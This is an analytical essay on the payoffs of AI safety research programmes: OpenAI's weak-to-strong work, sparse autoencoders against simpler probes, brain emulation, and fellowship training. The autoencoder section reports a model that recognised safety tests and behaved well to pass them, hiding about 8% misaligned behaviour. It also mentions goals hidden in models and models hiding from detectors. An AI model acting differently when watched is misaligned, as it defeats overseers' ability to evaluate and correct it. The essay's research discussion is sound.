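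The team had about 25 members when OpenAI dissolved it. Kahn (2024) reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the company's leaders routinely turned down the team's requests for extra chips. One of his sources said nobody had told the team whether the promised 20% meant 5% a year for four years or a tiny share until the final year. The shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas, and its best-known results belong to the first two stages.

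### Weak-to-strong generalization

People supervising a superhuman AI would be less capable than it is. No such AI existed in 2023, so in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) used a small model in place of the people and a much larger model in place of the AI. They trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained the large model on those labels, mistakes included. To measure the best the large model could do, they also trained a copy of it on correct answers.

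The large model might simply have learned to copy the small one's mistakes. Burns and colleagues hoped it wouldn't, because a model that can write complicated code probably also has some idea whether the code does what the user asked. The supervisor would then only have to draw out what the model already knew. They measured this by the share of the performance gap that the large model, the "student", recovered:

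gap recovered = (student − supervisor) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the small model gets 60% of questions right, and the large model gets 90% when trained on correct answers. If the large model gets 75% when trained on the small model's labels, it has recovered half of the gap.

On 22 language datasets, covering subjects such as ethics and common sense, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its supervisor was about as capable as GPT-2. When Burns and colleagues changed the training to reward GPT-4 for confident answers, even ones that contradicted the supervisor's, it recovered nearly 80%. They developed the method without using GPT-4 or about half of the language datasets, so they are unlikely to have tuned it to the test. But no method worked in every setting, and results were especially poor on the task closest to everyday alignment work, predicting which of ChatGPT's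 answers people would prefer.

The experiment is also probably easier than the real problem. GPT-4 was trained on a lot of text by people who could do these tasks, whereas a superhuman model may have no examples of superhuman work to learn from. Future models will also be very good at predicting human behaviour, so they may imitate their supervisors' mistakes more easily than GPT-4 did. Burns and colleagues pointed out both problems and did not recommend using their methods in practice.

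Researchers were still studying the setup in 2026. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on the student's errors. It concludes that the supervisor has to be accurate and well calibrated, and that too much training makes the student learn the supervisor's mistakes. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) compares four ways of training a strong model under weak supervision. It looks for cases where the strong model is confidently wrong about examples the weak one can't judge, and finds that variance in the strong model may give early warning of them. These papers are evidence that researchers use the setup, but not that companies use it to train products.

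It is harder to say how much of this would have happened anyway. Training one model on another's labels was an old technique, and "sandwiching," proposed in 2021, would test supervision methods with people less and more capable than the model. But earlier work had rarely used a student so much more capable than its teacher, and only OpenAI could have run the experiment on its unreleased models.

### Grants, and the goal itself

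The team also funded outside research through OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants*, which offered $10 million for work on weak-to-strong generalization, interpretability and related subjects. Grants ran from $100,000 to $2 million, and graduate students could get $150,000 for a year, half of it as a stipend. According to a comment on *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants*, at least half of the money came from Schmidt Futures, a philanthropic organisation.

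The University of Oxford (2024), whose engineers won a grant for interpretability, put the acceptance rate below 2%. Even if every grant had been for the maximum, leaving only five winners, that rate would imply more than 250 applications. If OpenAI kept its rankings, someone could compare the applicants who narrowly won grants with those who narrowly missed them.

Other researchers have since made progress toward the team's original goal. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports AI systems doing some alignment research and compares them with 28 people who had worked in AI safety for at least a year. It covers only ten failures, all measurable with public benchmarks or automated auditing tools, and warns that the results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. OpenAI set up the Superalignment team largely to deal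 with such research.

### Splitting a model's activity into features

Ambitious interpretability aims to reverse-engineer a whole network, so researchers have to make sense of its activations, the lists of numbers a model produces as it processes each word. Activations are hard to read because models represent more concepts than there are numbers in these lists, so each number helps to represent many unrelated concepts. Researchers call this superposition. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) wrote that his group was trying to resolve superposition to lay a foundation for the rest of the field.

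A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the mixing. It has a large dictionary of patterns, each a list of numbers as long as the activations. For each word, it gives every pattern a score, keeps only the k highest and adds up those patterns, weighted by their scores:

activations ≈ score₁ × pattern₁ + score₂ × pattern₂ + … + scoreₖ × patternₖ

Training adjusts the patterns and the scoring until the sum comes close to the real activations. Because only a few patterns can be active at once, each tends to represent something fairly specific. For a sentence from a French cookbook, the active patterns might be one for French, one for food and one for instructions. Nobody specifies the autoencoder's concepts in advance, so people or other AI models have to work out what each pattern responds to.

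In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million patterns on GPT-4's activations. Setting the number of patterns active at once (k) in advance made training easier to tune, and other changes left few "dead" patterns that never became active. OpenAI announced the work in *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), a few weeks after dissolving the Superalignment team, and released code and autoencoders for open models.

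Willison (2024), in *Extracting Concepts from GPT-4*, noted that Anthropic had announced a similar result for one of its Claude models only weeks before. So OpenAI probably added little to the finding that the technique works on large commercial models. Its autoencoder design has had more lasting influence. Llama Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for one of Meta's models, uses it.

### Tests against simpler methods

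Researchers had mostly judged sparse autoencoders by how closely they rebuilt the activations, which doesn't show whether the patterns they find are useful. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested them on probing, a practical task in which a small classifier uses a model's activations to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a sentence is grammatical.

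Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 datasets of such questions and used the activations of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. They used five standard methods as baselines. The simplest, logistic regression, multiplies each number in the activations by a weight and adds the results. The autoencoder probes did the same with the 16 or 128 patterns that differed most between "yes" and "no" examples. They then imagined a practitioner who tries every method on some practice data and uses the best one on new data. An autoencoder is worth having only if adding it to the available methods improves the practitioner's results.

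With plenty of good data, the practitioner chose an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 datasets and did slightly worse overall. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected autoencoders to help more in difficult conditions. They cut the training examples to as few as two, made one of the answers rare, mislabelled up to half of the examples, and tested the probes on a different kind of text from the training data. Autoencoders gave no consistent advantage in any of these conditions. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, one pattern that detected the phrase "living room" scored 0.99 in English but 0.64 after they translated the text into French.

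Anthropic's researchers had earlier reported a slight advantage for autoencoders on a single dataset, using probes that drew on every word of a prompt instead of only the last. When Kantamneni and colleagues used every word, autoencoders beat the baselines on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2%. That share fell to 8.7% when they also gave the baselines a good way to combine words.

At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested probes on one task that matters directly for safety, detecting users who want help with something harmful. They trained the probes on about 4,000 prompts, some disguised with jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to comply. They tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with unfamiliar jailbreaks. An ordinary linear probe scored 0.999. The researchers had expected probes that used only a few patterns to handle unfamiliar prompts better,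 because they would have less room to learn accidental features of the training data, but those probes did worse. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations. The probes' scores barely fell on familiar prompts but fell by 0.04 to 0.05 on unfamiliar ones, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded information needed for the task.

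The autoencoder did help them find a flaw in their data. One of its best patterns for separating harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, and only the harmless set turned out to contain questions. They corrected this before the main tests. The correction also helped the ordinary probe, so the comparison slightly understates what the autoencoder contributed. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws with autoencoders, but then found them with ordinary probes too.

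The two studies are not fully independent, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both. But they had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and had good reason to hope for a better result.

A useful tool can add nothing if another tool already does the same job. Suppose an autoencoder catches 95 of every 100 harmful requests, which would be valuable if nothing else could catch them. If a cheap probe catches those 95 and four more, the autoencoder adds nothing. It would also fail the direct-purchase test, because a funder who wanted a detector could have paid for the probe.

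This comparison does favour the probe in one respect, because it requires a predefined task with labelled examples, the conditions in which ordinary probes work best. An autoencoder needs no labels and can find things that nobody was looking for. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* makes a related objection, that interpretability research takes extra resources and then has to beat methods that don't, so the work that survives may not be the work that produced understanding. That is a fair point about research whose goal is understanding, but anyone who defends autoencoders as a practical byproduct has to show that they do something a simpler method can't.

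### The pragmatic and ambitious programmes

After these results, Google DeepMind's team gave autoencoder research a lower priority, and in late 2025 it announced a wider move to "pragmatic" interpretability. The team now chooses tasks on current models that stand in for problems with future ones, and tries the simplest methods first. It aims to limit open-ended exploration to about two weeks before looking for a task that can check the findings. The team regretted measuring its autoencoders by reconstruction error for so long, because it could not tell from a smaller error what the autoencoders could do.

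Its main example is the Anthropic case that Nanda cited, from the pre-release safety assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in existing tests had dropped to 0%, but the model had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well in order to pass them. Anthropic's researchers used a pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the activations that corresponded to awareness of being tested, and subtracted it as the model ran. With this awareness partly suppressed, misaligned behaviour appeared about 8% of the time. Autoencoders did no better than this much simpler method.

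The assessment would have been badly misleading without people who knew how to work with a model's internals, so the field deserves credit for a practical contribution to safety, though little of that credit belongs to autoencoders. DeepMind's team still values autoencoders for discovery, and cites a case in which they helped researchers extract a goal that others had hidden in a model. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* reports that some of the field's other findings have improved model designs, but better designs are not necessarily good for safety.

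Leo Gao, the first author of OpenAI's autoencoder paper, defended the ambitious programme in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compared studying a model from the outside to debugging a program by making it print messages, where each experiment reveals only a little and the results can mislead. A debugger shows the programmer all at once which assumptions were wrong. Gao thinks full understanding would help most with questions that behaviour alone can't settle, such as whether a model is secretly scheming. He hopes the field can produce a fully interpretable GPT-1, a small model from 2018, and learn from it how to do the same for GPT-2.

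Gao agrees that researchers need measurable results, but he would test the explanation itself. One of his tests replaces a model's activations with those predicted from a written explanation and checks whether the model still performs as well. DeepMind's team would instead judge ambitious work by what it achieves on practical tasks.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, published at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, reports that autoencoders trained on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, often score about as well on interpretability and reconstruction as those trained on real models. Weaker measures can therefore easily mislead, which supports DeepMind's complaint about reconstruction. The result is less of a problem for Gao's test, which requires the model to keep working, because a random network never worked.

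Readers of both essays also disagreed about what kind of research makes progress. One commenter under Gao's essay argued that simple detectors are limited, because using them to correct a model encourages it to hide what they detect. Under Google DeepMind's post, another commenter doubted that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance what their theories would change, and thought that demanding such forecasts steers people away from important science. Someone replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small steps.

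Gao's case rests on the size of the possible payoff, so the poor test results weaken it only if they make success less likely. Smith and colleagues thought they did. They argued that if autoencoders were ever going to serve ambitious goals, they should already make something new possible. This argument is persuasive about autoencoders but weaker against the newer circuit-finding technique that Gao favours. However, he concedes that this technique can't itself scale to the most advanced models, so researchers can't yet give it the kind of test that autoencoders failed.

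## Brain maps and the goal of whole-brain emulation

Sparse autoencoders had to compete with simpler methods that did the same job. Connectomes have fewer alternatives, and neuroscientists with no interest in copying a brain already use them, so there is little doubt that brain maps are useful. It is less clear whether people who wanted whole-brain emulation contributed much to making them, or whether the maps make advanced AI safer.

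### Why copy a brain

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, discusses the main ways emulation might reduce the risk from AI. People could copy someone they trust and have the copies supervise AI systems or do research. They could make an emulated person gradually more intelligent, hoping that a superintelligence that began as a human would keep human values. Or they could study an emulation as a working example of those values.

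Max Schons, who led the 2025 State of Brain Emulation report, started with a similar hope. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, he writes that the speed of AI development has made him less certain of it and that he now sees other, possibly greater benefits, such as running some mental-health experiments on a computer first.

The safety plans work only if the copy behaves like the original for the same internal reasons. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference between imitation and emulation with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary left out, it would probably make one up. An emulation would have the memory or report that it was missing.

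Building an emulation takes three kinds of work. Researchers record the activity of neurons in a living brain, often by making the cells glow when they fire. They then preserve a brain, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick, image them with an electron microscope and trace each neuron from one section to the next. Finally, they write a program in which the mapped neurons signal to one another, and compare the program's behaviour with the recordings and with the behaviour of a living animal. The recordings are necessary because the map shows which neurons touch but not how strongly they affect each other.

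### What the 2008 roadmap expected along the way

Sandberg and Bostrom wrote the field's first detailed plan, *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), after a workshop in Oxford. They argued that complete data about the brain's parts, and the rules by which each part changes from moment to moment, would be enough to emulate it, even if nobody understood the brain as a whole. Their milestones began with a simple animal such as the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, and continued through insects or snails, then mice, to humans.

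They also listed benefits that the work could bring without achieving whole-brain emulation. A database of the brain's neurons and connections would be "immensely useful for research", they wrote, as genomics had been for cell biology. Simulated animals could give scientists faster and cheaper tests of biomedical ideas, and partial results could improve pattern recognition, AI and devices that connect brains to computers. They did not give AI safety as a reason for pursuing emulation. They made these claims 16 years before anyone finished a map of an adult fly's brain, so the claims can be checked against the results.

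### Complete maps, partial recordings

Mapping has gone further than the other steps toward whole-brain emulation. The 2024 map of a female fruit fly's brain covers 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses, the contacts through which neurons signal. Software traced the neurons, and hundreds of researchers and volunteers in the FlyWire project corrected its mistakes. Scientists have also finished a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord. In mice, the largest dense map covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain, with roughly 120,000 neurons.

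Recording neural activity lags well behind mapping. No one has yet recorded more than 90% of the individual neurons in any animal's brain at once. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the closest attempts cover about 80% of a zebrafish larva's brain and half of the worm's neurons. *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025) gives a figure of about 1% for the fruit fly. Unlike the fly, the zebrafish has good recordings but a map that researchers are still correcting.

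*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short summary of the report, projects that the cost of mapping one neuron will approach $1 by 2030. At that price, mapping a mouse brain, with 70 million neurons, would cost $70 million, and mapping a human brain would cost $86 billion. The projection is bold, since the cost took almost 40 years to fall to about $100 per neuron for small animals and would have to fall another hundredfold in about five years. Schons put the cost for mice at more than $1,000 per neuron in 2025.

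The optimism rests mostly on AI. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, estimated that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and that correcting the tracing by hand would cost another $7–21 billion. Schons now thinks the whole job could be done in about five years for $100 million. One reason is that software from Google can do much of the correcting. Another is a technique that swells brain tissue to twenty times its size, so that ordinary light microscopes can follow the neurons.

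Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide are dedicated to brain emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 even counting those in overlapping fields.

### From sugar to a moving proboscis

In 2024, Philip Shiu, Kristin Scott and colleagues at Berkeley published the best-known test of what a fly brain map can predict. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, describes the test step by step.

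Each neuron in the model adds up the signals it receives, slowly leaks charge, fires when the total reaches a threshold, and then resets to zero. A connection's strength depends on how many synapses the map shows between two cells, so a cell with 40 synapses onto a neuron has four times the influence of a cell with 10. Whether the connection excites or inhibits depends on its chemical messenger, which other software had predicted from the microscope images. Everything else, including the threshold, is the same for every neuron, because nobody can measure these properties cell by cell.

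The researchers switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, which in a real fly sit on the proboscis (its feeding tube) and the legs. The activity passed through several layers of cells and reached a motor neuron called MN9, which extends the proboscis, as a real fly does when it touches something sweet. The model also predicted which cells in between should become active, and which of them would extend the proboscis if activated directly, without any sugar.

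The team then tested those predictions in living flies using optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons respond to light. Some predictions held and others failed. The successes are good evidence that the wiring alone contains a lot of information about behaviour, because the model included little else and the experiments could have contradicted it. Other researchers have since used the model to predict activity involved in taste, grooming and walking.

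The model can't learn, and it has no hormones or other chemicals that change how a fly's whole brain responds. Shiu himself has stressed how simplified it is. It predicts what particular groups of neurons do, which is valuable to biologists, but it is still far from an emulated fly.

Mouse models have a weaker basis. For a 2020 model of about 52,000 neurons in the visual cortex, researchers inferred the connections from many separate datasets. They then adjusted the model until its activity matched recordings from live mice, so the match is not an independent prediction. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* describes a much larger simulation of the mouse cortex, with nearly ten million neurons, on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. It also drew on databases of cell types and connection patterns rather than a complete map of one mouse's synapses.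 Researchers hope to use it to study how seizures spread, but for now it mainly shows that a computer can run a model of that size.

### The fly that moved too well

In March 2026 a start-up called Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked, cleaned its head, turned toward a smell and ate. The company announced that it had "uploaded" a fly. A few days later, in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), the company called the work "still very much a work-in-progress" and credited the public fly connectome and other groups' models.

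Two weeks after the announcement, researchers reported that a network based on the worm's connectome could control a simulated fly's body. The news site The Transmitter covered the result in *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. A worm has no legs, so the training that connected the network to the body presumably supplied much of the skill. Lifelike movement is therefore weak evidence that a model's brain is right, whereas the sugar experiment involved claims about particular neurons that could be proved wrong.

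Carboncopies, a group that supports emulation, disputed the upload claim and called for agreed standards of success. Zanichelli and colleagues had already named the lack of such standards as one of the field's main problems. They disclose in a later edition of their report that Shiu owns shares in Eon, so some of the people best placed to set the standards have money at stake.

Other work from 2026 is more solid. A map published in Nature in June covers the fly's entire nervous system and its links with the rest of the body. According to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*, the map challenges the idea that a central controller directs behaviour, and points to local circuits spread through the body. Biologists can use this finding without any emulation. It also suggests that copying a brain without its body may leave out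 part of what produces an animal's behaviour.

In May the Allen Institute, a nonprofit research centre in Seattle, reported that scientists estimated full emulations of a fly and a zebrafish larva were three to eight years away, and that a human emulation would likely take a few decades.

### The worm that nobody has emulated

Earlier forecasts for a much simpler animal, the worm, were far too optimistic. Scientists have had a nearly complete map of its nervous system since 1986. In 2004 a Japanese team built a virtual worm that reacted to a poke on the head. The team did not know the electrical properties of real worm neurons, so it used machine learning to find values that produced the right reaction.

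According to the magazine Asterisk, the next attempt began as a New Year's resolution. On 1 January 2010 an engineer, Giovanni Idili, announced on Twitter that he wanted to simulate the worm's whole brain. Stephen Larson, a graduate student in neuroscience, saw the post, and by early 2011 the two had a team. Their project, OpenWorm, was a loose group of academics who wanted to build a complete, realistic, open-source simulation of the worm. They combined the worm's wiring with models of its muscles and of the channels that carry current in and out of its cells, but most of their data came from dead worms.

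David Dalrymple, who later designed Safeguarded AI, thought the missing data had to come from living animals. At MIT he started Nemaload, a project to disturb a worm's neurons many thousands of times using optogenetics and record how the other neurons responded. In 2011 he wrote on LessWrong that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if the problem was still open in 2020. He dropped Nemaload in 2012, and the problem was still open in 2025.

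Dalrymple had probably identified the right obstacle but started too early. The established way to measure a neuron's electrical properties was to attach an electrode to it, which was practical for about three neurons at a time. The fluorescent proteins and fast microscopes that let researchers watch many neurons at once arrived between 2013 and 2015, from groups trying to see living cells better. According to the summary of the 2025 report, a lack of good experimental data is still the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms.

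Newer models have improved on OpenWorm without solving the problem. BAAIWorm, a Chinese model, links a simulated nervous system to a body so that each affects the other, but Schons describes its behaviour as limited and often inaccurate. OpenWorm still exists, and its software could be modestly useful if adapted to other animals. The summary suggests funding that work so that researchers can compare their models more easily. Dalrymple later proposed a plan for emulating humans, which researchers including Anders Sandberg, a co-author of the 2008 roadmap, debate in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*

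### Who paid for the maps

Sandberg and Bostrom sorted the technologies needed for emulation by who would otherwise develop them, which made it possible to test how much the goal of emulation contributed. They expected the mass market to drive computing, while microscopy, image processing and computational neuroscience would depend on research budgets and niche uses. They thought the remaining technologies were relatively specific to emulation and needed the most support. These included scanning large volumes of tissue, reading a neuron's function from images, and automatically identifying cell types, synapses and connections.

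If people who wanted emulation were driving the field, their influence should be clearest in that last group. There has been a lot of progress there, and software now traces neurons, finds synapses and predicts their chemical messengers. But most of the money came from people with other aims. The US National Institutes of Health, the world's largest funder of neuroscience, aims to improve health, and its BRAIN Initiative helped pay for FlyWire. IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services, launched MICrONS, which mapped the cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, in the hope of improving machine learning. A funder worried about AI might count that motive against the project.

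The main imaging methods have a similar history. A team at the Janelia Research Campus, a biology institute in Virginia, developed the best-known fluorescent proteins for watching neurons fire. Researchers at Columbia University developed one of the fast microscopes.

Even the fly model began as research on feeding, in a laboratory that studies taste. Shiu later moved from ordinary neuroscience into emulation, co-writing the emulation report and taking a stake in an emulation company. Most of the spillovers also seem to have gone from neuroscience to emulation, whose supporters adopted the maps, microscopes and models that neuroscientists had already produced.

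The goal of emulation can be credited with OpenWorm, the roadmap, the 2025 report with its public datasets, and part of the output of the European Union's billion-euro Human Brain Project, which began with the aim of simulating a human brain. It may deserve more credit than funding records show, because some of the scientists who built the mapping tools may have hoped for emulation without saying so in a grant application, and the idea may have drawn others into the field. If such people brought the fly map forward by three months, and the map stays useful for ten years, the speed-up calculation gives an additionality of 2.5%. The real lead might be several times longer without changing the conclusion much.

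A funder can also apply the direct-purchase test using cost estimates from supporters of emulation. The summary of the 2025 report estimates that emulating an animal with fewer than a million neurons would cost a few hundred million dollars at the low end. It also lists cheaper projects, starting at about $10 million, which include recording and then mapping the brains of 5 to 20 insects. A funder who only wants the data can buy a lot of it without paying for an emulation.

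That last project also shows what emulation could add. To learn how wiring produces activity, researchers need a recording of neural activity and a wiring map from the same animal, with important molecules labelled. Zanichelli and colleagues describe such matched datasets as exceptionally rare. Biologists who study one circuit can often manage without them, but researchers emulating a whole brain can't, so a programme to emulate a fly would probably collect data that few others were about to collect.

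### Whether emulation can arrive in time

Emulation can make advanced AI safer only if it exists when people are building advanced AI. The 2026 LessWrong essay concludes that it probably won't be ready in time. It quotes Schons, who estimates that the first convincing mouse emulation will cost about $1 billion and arrive in the 2030s. He expects a human emulation to cost tens of billions and arrive by the late 2040s, though he says that date could slip by 20 to 50 years. The essay predicts AI that matches humans across most tasks within 20 years, and probably within 5 to 10.

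Even the human emulation in that estimate might be of limited use, because most plans keep the strength of every connection constant. Such a model could behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but could not learn or form new memories. To do better, researchers would need to know how neurons change over hours and days, which depends on proteins, hormones and sleep, and on processes they can't yet track across a living brain.

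Powerful AI could speed up the work, but some steps would still take months. The essay allows 3 to 12 months to work out how neurons change, partly because laboratory-grown neurons need one to three months to mature. Testing the method on mice would take 2 to 4 months, and scanning a human brain another 2 to 4. The total is 7 to 20 months, during which AI would keep improving.

The first emulations would also be expensive. The essay estimates that running one would take 10,000 to 40,000 advanced AI chips and cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, while a human expert costs about $200 an hour. A group that wanted trustworthy human judgment could hire a hundred experts for the price of one emulation. The emulated person might not be trustworthy either, since small errors in the model could affect them like a drug.

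The essay's most favourable case for emulation is a world in which governments have agreed to stop developing more powerful AI until emulations are ready. It assumes a 1% chance that such a halt happens and that emulations would be useful, and that having them would then cut the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points. Spending $100 million now would bring emulations forward by about nine days, which gives roughly a 0.3% chance that the money decides whether they arrive before the halt collapses. Multiplying these figures gives a reduction in risk of about three in a million. The author calls the calculation very simple, and each input is a guess. If the chance of a useful halt were 10%, the result would be ten times larger. But a funder would have to be far more optimistic about several inputs at once for emulation to look like a good way to spend money on AI safety.

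The calculation leaves out byproducts that could help with alignment before anyone finishes an emulation. The essay accepts that neuroscience might explain how brains form values or respond to rewards, and that such findings would come long before a complete copy. Similarly, a commenter on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* is enthusiastic about some connectomics projects, despite mostly sharing the post's worry that partial progress would speed up AI. On this view, a funder should pay to map the brain circuits that matter for alignment, whether or not anyone ever emulates the animal they came from.

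## Researchers trained by speculative programmes

Defenders of failed programmes often point to the people the programmes trained, who can use their skills elsewhere. Japan's Fifth Generation computer project, for example, is said to have left behind about 100 trained engineers.

The argument is that an ambitious goal recruits people who would otherwise have worked on something else. They gain skills by working on a hard problem and meet other researchers and possible employers, then move to other projects when the programme ends and do useful work there. A programme can help even if some of these steps fail, since someone who was already heading into the field may still learn faster. But however impressive its alumni, a programme adds nothing if it recruits people who would have entered the field anyway and teaches them what they would have learned anyway.

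This kind of influence was partly a goal for MIRI. MIRI says that from 2013, alongside its agent foundations research, it wanted the alignment field outside the organisation to get off to a good start.

### Where the agent foundations researchers went

MIRI (2024) announced that its agent foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, would leave at the end of June that year to work independently. The change was hard on the researchers. Abram Demski reported in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (abramdemski, 2024) that by August he had been out of a job for a little over a month. He had spent much of his research time that year discussing MIRI's decision, and later applying for grants and jobs.

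Supporters set up AFFINE, the Agent Foundations Field Network, which applied for funding on behalf of several former MIRI researchers but raised relatively little. It has since turned to training newcomers. In spring 2026, 30 participants spent a month at its first seminar in a village near Prague, where Demski was one of the mentors.

Demski and Garrabrant have also joined a new team at an organisation called Resolution. According to Gillen, in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, the team's five members will continue in the spirit of the MIRI team and plan to hire interns and junior researchers later. So two of MIRI's best-known theorists have kept their skills and are still working on much the same theory. The argument for spillovers usually assumes that researchers move to a different kind of project, which these two have not done.

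Peter Barnett moved from technical alignment to governance research at MIRI. He has a master's degree in physics, and he worked on AI safety in the first cohort of the MATS fellowship and then at the Center for Human-Compatible AI. He joined MIRI in December 2022 to work on technical alignment. MIRI now lists him on its technical governance team, where he studies the limits of AI evaluations and their role in regulation. At least two other organisations had already trained him, so it is hard to say how much credit MIRI deserves.

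### What the follow-up surveys measured

There is more data on MATS, a training programme that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers for about three months. It is not a moonshot, but its surveys show how hard it is to measure what happens to people after training.

In 2024 MATS surveyed people from its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. It received 72 replies, a response rate of 46%, which implies about 157 alumni. Of those who replied, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control and 29% were doing alignment research independently, a total of 78%. The share among all alumni could be anywhere from 36%, if none of those who did not reply worked in the field, to 90%, if all of them did.

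*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* avoids this problem by looking up the profiles of more than 600 alumni of nine fellowships, including MATS. It finds that around 80% are still in AI safety, which suggests that the people who skipped the MATS survey were not very different from those who answered it. But the analysis did not formally define working in AI safety, and its author calls the figure preliminary.

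A training programme's success rate depends on how success is defined. "Independent research", for example, can describe someone with a good grant or someone between jobs. When MATS followed up 36 people who had stayed on for an extension of the programme, 61% were working full-time on AI safety within five months and another 22% were doing some safety-related work. The success rate is therefore 61%, or 83% if the second group is counted.

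The gap is even wider for Refine, an incubator that tried to produce researchers with radically new approaches to alignment. The start-up Conjecture ran it once, for five people. Afterwards, two were pursuing research ideas that were not radically different from existing ones, one was still developing an idea, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one wanted to learn more before working on alignment. Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022) scores this as zero out of five. By the looser standard that MATS uses, it might have been four out of five. All five said the programme had been more useful than what they would have done otherwise, and the organiser expected most or all of them to contribute to the field. He still called the pilot a failure because it had missed the goal he set in advance.

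A newer MATS survey, from 2025, is harder to use. MATS could match 106 of the 123 respondents to its records. Of the 18 respondents from the latest cohort, 94% are listed as working at an AI safety organisation and 100% at a leading AI company. Either the categories overlap almost completely or the count is wrong. MATS also warns that successful alumni were more likely to reply.

Several programmes can also claim the same success. One respondent to the 2024 survey said that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, "would counterfactually not exist without MATS". But both of Apollo's co-founders had also been through AI Safety Camp, a much cheaper programme that has run since 2018. More than 10% of the people in the 600-profile dataset did a second fellowship. If every programme counts all its alumni in full, the field will seem to have gained more researchers than it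 has, much as crediting every research area with a whole patent inflated the NIH figures.

AI Safety Camp paid for an outside assessment and published it. The assessors warned that the camp attracts people already interested in AI safety, so participants who seem to become active because of it might have done so anyway.

### Selection and training

A programme can have successful alumni because it picked people who were going to succeed or because it made them better researchers. The surveys mostly measure the two effects together. In the 2024 survey, 30% of respondents said they would have joined MATS without any stipend, and people that keen would probably have looked for another way into alignment research.

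Suppose a moonshot has 40 alumni, and 30 of them now work in AI safety. The programme could truthfully report that 75% of its alumni work in the field. But if 20 of the 30 would have done so anyway, the programme accounts for only 10.

The organisers of an introductory AI safety course tried to estimate how many participants entered the field because of it. Of the 342 participants in 2022, they found 123 working roughly full-time on AI safety about two years later. When they applied, 18 of the 123 were already doing so, 85 wanted to enter the field, and 20 had expressed no interest in such a career. The organisers believed that most of those 20 would not have been in the field without the course. If only people without a prior interest are counted, the course accounts for at most 20 of the 123, or 16%. It may also have helped some of the 85 find better jobs sooner, but that is a smaller benefit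 per person.

When asked what difference a programme made, alumni can only guess. In the MATS survey, 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. That figure combines two very different answers, which makes the result look stronger than it is. Only 10% said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months.

Tracking the applicants who narrowly missed a place would give better evidence, and MATS may have enough of them. About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026. It made about 120 offers and put about 63 more people on a waiting list (MATS, 2026). Selection is also imprecise. In three earlier cohorts, the information in applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings. Those ratings cover only people who got in, so applications may separate strong candidates from weak ones better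 across the whole pool, but luck probably matters a lot near the cutoff.

Suppose that 18 months later 80% of the people with offers worked in AI safety, compared with 60% of those on the waiting list, few of whom had eventually got places. The difference would be 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 14 points, so one cohort would be enough to detect a large effect but not a small one. None of the main fellowships appears to have published a comparison like this.

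### The cost of one more researcher

Suppose the moonshot with 40 alumni cost $6 million. That is $200,000 for each of the 30 who work in AI safety, but $600,000 for each of the 10 who work in it because of the programme.

MATS, a programme whose only purpose is training, offers each fellow a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing, plus housing, meals, travel and a research manager. If the full cost is $60,000 a person, which is a guess, training 40 people costs $2.4 million. If the programme also adds 10 researchers, each costs $240,000, compared with $600,000 for the moonshot. It would match the moonshot's cost per researcher by adding only four.

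This comparison is unfair to the moonshot in one way, because its $6 million also paid for research. Under the direct-purchase test, its 10 additional researchers justify at most $2.4 million of the budget. The research and the chance of success have to justify the other $3.6 million.

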